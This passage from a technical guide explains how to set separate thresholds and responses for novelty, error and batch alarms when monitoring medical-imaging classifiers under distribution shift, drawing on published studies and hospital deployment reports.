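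The extra condition would probably have helped with Diabetes, where TabPFN was slightly more certain about the planned admissions than about the emergencies. But μ tracks accuracy only if the network's confidence on the new data matches how often it is right, and nobody can check that without labels. If a stain makes the classifier confidently wrong, μ stays near zero and the condition cancels a correct alarm.

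To find out whether the stain has raised the error rate, the laboratory can have pathologists reread a random sample of slides after an alarm. In a sample of 100, they should find about 5 errors if the rate is still 5%, and about 20 if it has risen to 20%. Chance typically moves those counts by only 2 to 4. The laboratory should also have a random sample reread every month, even without an alarm, because a change in the diagnostic criteria will never trigger one.

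## Setting separate thresholds and responses for each kind of alarm

Each kind of alarm needs its own response, and its threshold should depend on the resources that response requires. Consider a laboratory that scores every slide for novelty and likely error, and rereads a random sample each month. It gains little from separating these three sources of alarms if every alarm sends the same message to the same pathologist.

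### A response for each combination

Two questions decide what to do with a single slide. Is it unfamiliar, and is the classifier likely to be wrong?

| | Classifier probably right | Classifier probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar slide | Accept the answer. | Send the slide to a pathologist, along with the classifier's leading diagnoses. |
| Unfamiliar slide | Accept the answer, log the slide, and have a pathologist label a random sample of the log. | Withhold the answer, have a pathologist read the slide from scratch, and tell whoever is responsible for the classifier. |

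The two-threshold acceptance rule used in double scoring would reject every unfamiliar slide. This table accepts an unfamiliar slide if the classifier's answer looks sound, so pathologists don't have to review every slide when a new scanner makes them all look unfamiliar.

Here is what happens to the laboratory's four problem slides if both scores behave as one would expect.

| Slide | Unfamiliar? | Probably wrong? | Response |
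|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma from the new scanner | Yes | No | Accepted and logged |
| New stain, classifier unsure | Yes | Yes | Withheld and escalated |
| Ambiguous tissue, old scanner and stain | No | Yes | Sent to a pathologist |
| Small-cell carcinoma, confidently labelled adenocarcinoma | Yes | No | Accepted and logged |

The last response is wrong. If a pathologist labels one logged slide in ten, nine in ten such mistakes go out uncorrected. The laboratory can reduce the damage by setting a second, higher novelty limit and sending every slide above it to a pathologist, however confident the classifier is. That limit will still miss small-cell slides that closely resemble the known cancers, and the laboratory has to reset it after changing scanners.

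Even familiar slides with confident answers need an occasional check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that AI has passed as normal. Radiologists would not otherwise read these X-rays, so the usual audits of disagreements between AI and radiologists would be impossible.

### The price of one more true alarm

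Harmful inputs are usually rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. For example, a service might receive 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful inputs and has a 1% false alarm rate would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones each day, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

The service can use several limits on the same score. The middle row of this table shows the detector just described, and the detection rates in the other two rows are made up.

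| Limit for | Harmful inputs caught | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 99% | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Review | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Escalation | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

At three minutes per alarm, one person could handle every alarm above the escalation limit in a long working day. Handling every alarm above the review limit would take about 55 hours, a day's work for seven people. Logging uses little more than storage, so its limit can be much looser.

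The choice of limit should depend on how many extra alarms staff must review to find each additional harmful input, rather than on the average across all alarms. At the review limit, staff look at about 12 alarms for each harmful input they find. But moving from the escalation limit to the review limit adds 924 alarms and finds only 25 more harmful inputs, or one for about every 37 extra alarms. The looser limit is worthwhile only if missing a harmful input is worse than doing 37 reviews. The same calculation works for any alarm once the laboratory has roughly estimated the burden of a response and the harm of a miss in the same units.

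The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of product. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published trials and cohorts, describes the saving in reading time as a result of the threshold the operator chooses, and therefore does not average the savings across studies.

False alarms also add up when several detectors run at once. Five independent detectors with a false alarm rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%, or about 4,900 false alarms a day instead of 999 with one detector. The combined rate is lower if the detectors react to the same inputs. Splitting a total allowance of 1% equally would give each detector 0.2%, so each would catch less. An unequal split can give most of the allowance to an alarm for dangerous errors.

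### Different limits for different answers

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, monitored a commercial program for detecting bleeding in head scans. They had no access to its inner workings, so they trained five networks to do the same task and counted how many agreed with each of the program's answers. They used this count to sort the answers into groups of increased, similar or decreased confidence. When confidence is decreased, radiologists should ignore the program and read the scan as usual.

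Confidence decreased if at most two of the five networks agreed when the program reported a bleed, but only if none agreed when it reported no bleed. The table compares the share of false alarms with the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists correct every flagged error.

| Scans that show a bleed | "Bleed" answers: gain | "Bleed" answers: false alarms | "No bleed" answers: gain | "No bleed" answers: false alarms |
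|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, "no bleed" is nearly always right, so an alarm on that answer usually wastes time. Fang and colleagues conclude that this alarm was worthwhile only at a bleed prevalence of 30%, close to the rate among their emergency patients. But their comparison gives a corrected error and a false alarm equal weight. A missed bleed can kill, so a hospital may reasonably keep the alarm at 5% prevalence too.

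No limit would have caught every error, because all five networks agreed with the program on 138 of the 592 scans it got wrong. Most of these scans showed very small bleeds or features that look very much like a bleed.

### When to investigate and when to stop

The monthly reread can raise an alarm about the classifier as a whole. Suppose the laboratory investigates if pathologists find 10 or more errors in 100 random slides, and suspends the classifier if they find 13 or more.

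| True error rate | Chance of an investigation | Chance of a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 97% |

With these limits, the laboratory would investigate needlessly about once in three years and suspend needlessly about once in 55 years. A rise to 8% would trigger an investigation in only about 28% of months, so the laboratory needs a larger sample or a sequential risk test to catch it soon. An alarm from a label-free monitor such as CALD or D3M is a good reason to bring the next reread forward, but not to retrain.

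*High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. It advises investigating the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain, and recommends an assessment whenever the scanner, stain or software changes. The fix may be much smaller than retraining. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift that required recalibrating the threshold.

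An organisation with several sites should also run the batch alarm separately at each one. In simulations with breast cancer images, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found that monitors for individual sites detected drift better than one central monitor, with F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher.

### Working out which kind of shift it is

An investigation starts by identifying what changed, because the wrong remedy can make things worse. If a screening campaign brings in more healthy patients, the laboratory can adjust the classifier's probabilities to the new class mix. If the new scanner caused the change, the same adjustment may distort probabilities that were accurate.

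Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, separate these cases without labels.

1. Run Rabanser and colleagues' test on the classifier's outputs, and compare the features that a network trained without labels gives old and new images. Divide the permitted false alarm rate among all these tests.
2. If any test raises an alarm, estimate the new class mix from the classifier's outputs, and resample the old images to match it.
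3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, only the class mix changed.
4. If it remains, the images themselves changed. When the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, the class mix changed as well.

Output tests and feature tests are both necessary. On mammograms from different scanners, with 250 examinations, output tests detected only 25% of the shifts, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Output tests were better at detecting changes in the class mix. On chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, the full procedure correctly identified 95% of pure class-mix changes and 85% of mixed changes, with 1,000 images in most tests. The procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both change the images, and it does not measure harm.

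*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, released in October 2025, tries to identify the type of shift for a single image. It argues that one score cannot do this, because two different shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. The proof makes some images more common and others with the same score rarer, which changes the data but not the distribution of scores. However, the same method works on any set of measurements that gives different images the same values, so using several scores reduces the number of indistinguishable shifts but does not eliminate them.

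The DISC method uses a diffusion model trained on familiar images. It adds noise to an image at 10 or 20 levels, removes the noise, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions in several ways, including pixel differences, texture, and similarity measured by another network. A small classifier then learns to identify the type of shift from all these differences. With five types, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

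| Information used to name the shift | Familiar data: CIFAR-10 | Familiar data: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single ordinary score | 53% | 23% |
| All ordinary scores together | 71% | 34% |
| DISC | 71% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, a simple combination of ordinary scores did as well as DISC, which needs far more computation for each image. DISC's advantage on ImageNet is large, but the five types it had to distinguish there were separate image collections, including handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Telling digits from photographs is much easier than telling a faded stain from a badly focused scanner. DISC detected mirrored ImageNet photographs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 51%, and reached only 56% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The small classifier also needs examples of every type, so it cannot identify a type missing from those examples.

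### Testing a repair before making it

The laboratory can know the type of shift without knowing how much a repair would help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) proposed estimating the benefit by recreating the shift on old data with known labels. It separates changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs.

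The main example is a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening counts can fall because users are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a failed link between two data tables fills the counts with zeros even though users' habits haven't changed. Importance weighting, an existing method, assumes that the population changed and gives more weight to old users who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport, another existing method, assumes that the same kind of users now have different recorded values. The table shows the error in the estimated F1 score, in points.

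| What really changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| The link between tables failed | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right but can be worse than doing nothing when that assumption is wrong. Leest and colleagues combine the two kinds of change.

1. Use the pipeline's own records to find faults, such as the share of failed links or the age of the stored data.
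2. Introduce the same faults into the old, labelled data at the same rate.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the result and score it against the known labels. This estimates its current performance.
5. Repeat with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated gain from that repair.

If an update to its scanner software started compressing images more heavily, the laboratory could compress its archived slide images in the same way and run the classifier on them. If the error rate rose from 5% to 9%, undoing the update should lower it by about four percentage points. A new stain is harder to recreate, because someone would have to cut and stain the archived tissue again.

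In tests with simulated missing data on 12 public datasets, combining both changes gave an average error of 2.6 points in the estimated F1 score, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. For the subscription model, accounting for the current population cut the error in the estimated repair gain from 2.4 to 1.6 points of F1. On a loan dataset with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a smaller F1 error than the combined method, 2.9 points against 3.4.

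A 12-week run of the subscription model, with five simulated faults, showed why repairs should not be ranked by the size of the alarm. In week 6, the link to user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have gained little, and a changed payment code mattered most. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have lowered F1, because the model would have missed more users who were about to cancel. The method failed badly in week 8, when performance dropped sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults caused the drop, and reweighting did not reproduce it.

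These results assume that engineers have identified the faults correctly. In a test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified. The experiments used only tabular data, so the method remains untested on images.

### Taking the picture again

Sometimes the easiest repair is to take a better picture. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them using different camera settings, with the lights on and off. They call the resulting 202,000 photographs ImageNet-ES.

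| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Best manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 94.7% |

Good camera settings raised accuracy by 10 to 48 points over automatic exposure across the networks tested. EfficientNet-B0 with the best settings beat OpenCLIP-h, which is about 120 times larger, with automatic exposure. Training a ResNet-50 on some of these photographs raised its accuracy by only about six points.

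These gains are an upper limit, because Baek and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best settings. A fixed setting is also unlikely to be enough, since switching the lights on or off changed accuracy by up to 18 points even when the settings stayed the same. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore presents a method that chooses settings while the camera is in use, looking for those that help the network tell objects apart.

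The error score is the better trigger for a retake. Across the settings, average MSP rose and fell with accuracy, but ViM scores marked many images as familiar when the network got almost all of them wrong. The laboratory could rescan or refocus a doubtful slide once before sending it to a pathologist. It should also keep the original scan, because some of the settings that worked best for the networks made pictures too pale for people to read easily.

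### How hospitals have handled their alarms

Detailed accounts from hospitals are scarce. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) say in *State of the AI* that they found few reports of practical experience when they stepped up monitoring of the 17 radiology algorithms released at the Mayo Clinic.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs at six hospitals and handles different problems in different ways. Cases with low confidence or conflicting results go to a person. If a model's performance differs too much between groups of patients, engineers test it again in "silent mode", where it runs but clinicians do not see its answers. If that doesn't solve the problem, the engineers return to an earlier version of the model.

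At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read X-ray films of the heart's arteries received 607 jobs between June 6 and July 22, 2026, and 92 failed, all because the study contained no images of the required type. The platform rejected those jobs before the model ran, and it displayed the reason. A simple file check was the right alarm here, since a novelty score would have been a slow way to find the same problem.

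Clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports from these models over 13 weeks. Of 638 ratings, 140 were negative, including 41 for a missed finding and 19 for the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians review flagged cases more often than others, so the ratings are not a fair estimate of accuracy. They do not report how many low-confidence cases went to a person or how many of those were errors, and another hospital would need both figures to set its thresholds.

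*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold that depends on time since admission. At an intensive care unit in Bern, a model warned staff about failing circulation or breathing, and 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour after admission. Alarms in that hour were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, and doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending them. This is a sensible use of the records, though it relies on staff noticing without an alarm when a patient is failing on arrival.

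The same records showed that the predicted risk fell as blood tests aged, which no alarm had detected. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, it fell from 0.18 when the latest test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when the test was more than 22 hours old. A falling score could reassure a doctor when it only meant that the data were old. The remedy is to add an alarm for the age of the blood test and order a new test when it goes off.

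A batch alarm in Bern also shows why retraining should wait. A running statistic tracking the gap between the model's AUROC for men and for women briefly rose to 0.231, just over its limit of 0.225. Noori and colleagues think the small numbers of patients in each 18-day period probably caused the spike.

### When a single alarm is better

Every extra alarm adds thresholds to maintain. Two scores with two limits each, set separately for three scanners, make 12 thresholds, and the laboratory has to recheck them all whenever the classifier changes. Setting each threshold accurately also takes enough data. A limit that flags 1% of 1,000 familiar slides depends on ten of them, and the true false alarm rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.6%. A mistake in any of the 12 can overload one person with work or let errors through unnoticed.

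Separate limits also accept slides that barely pass both, a weakness they share with double scoring. A combined score avoids this if the laboratory has some evidence for how to weight its two parts.

A single alarm is better when every alarm leads to the same action. If pathologists have time to reread ten of the day's 200 slides, and would reread each one the same way whatever caused the alarm, the laboratory can rank the slides by one combined score and take the top ten. It has no threshold to set, and the workload stays the same after a change of scanner. However, on a day with many errors, more of them will fall outside the top ten.

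The laboratory should add another alarm only if someone would respond to it differently and has time to do so. A scanner fault warrants its own alarm because it requires a technician to repair the scanner, not someone to reread slides.
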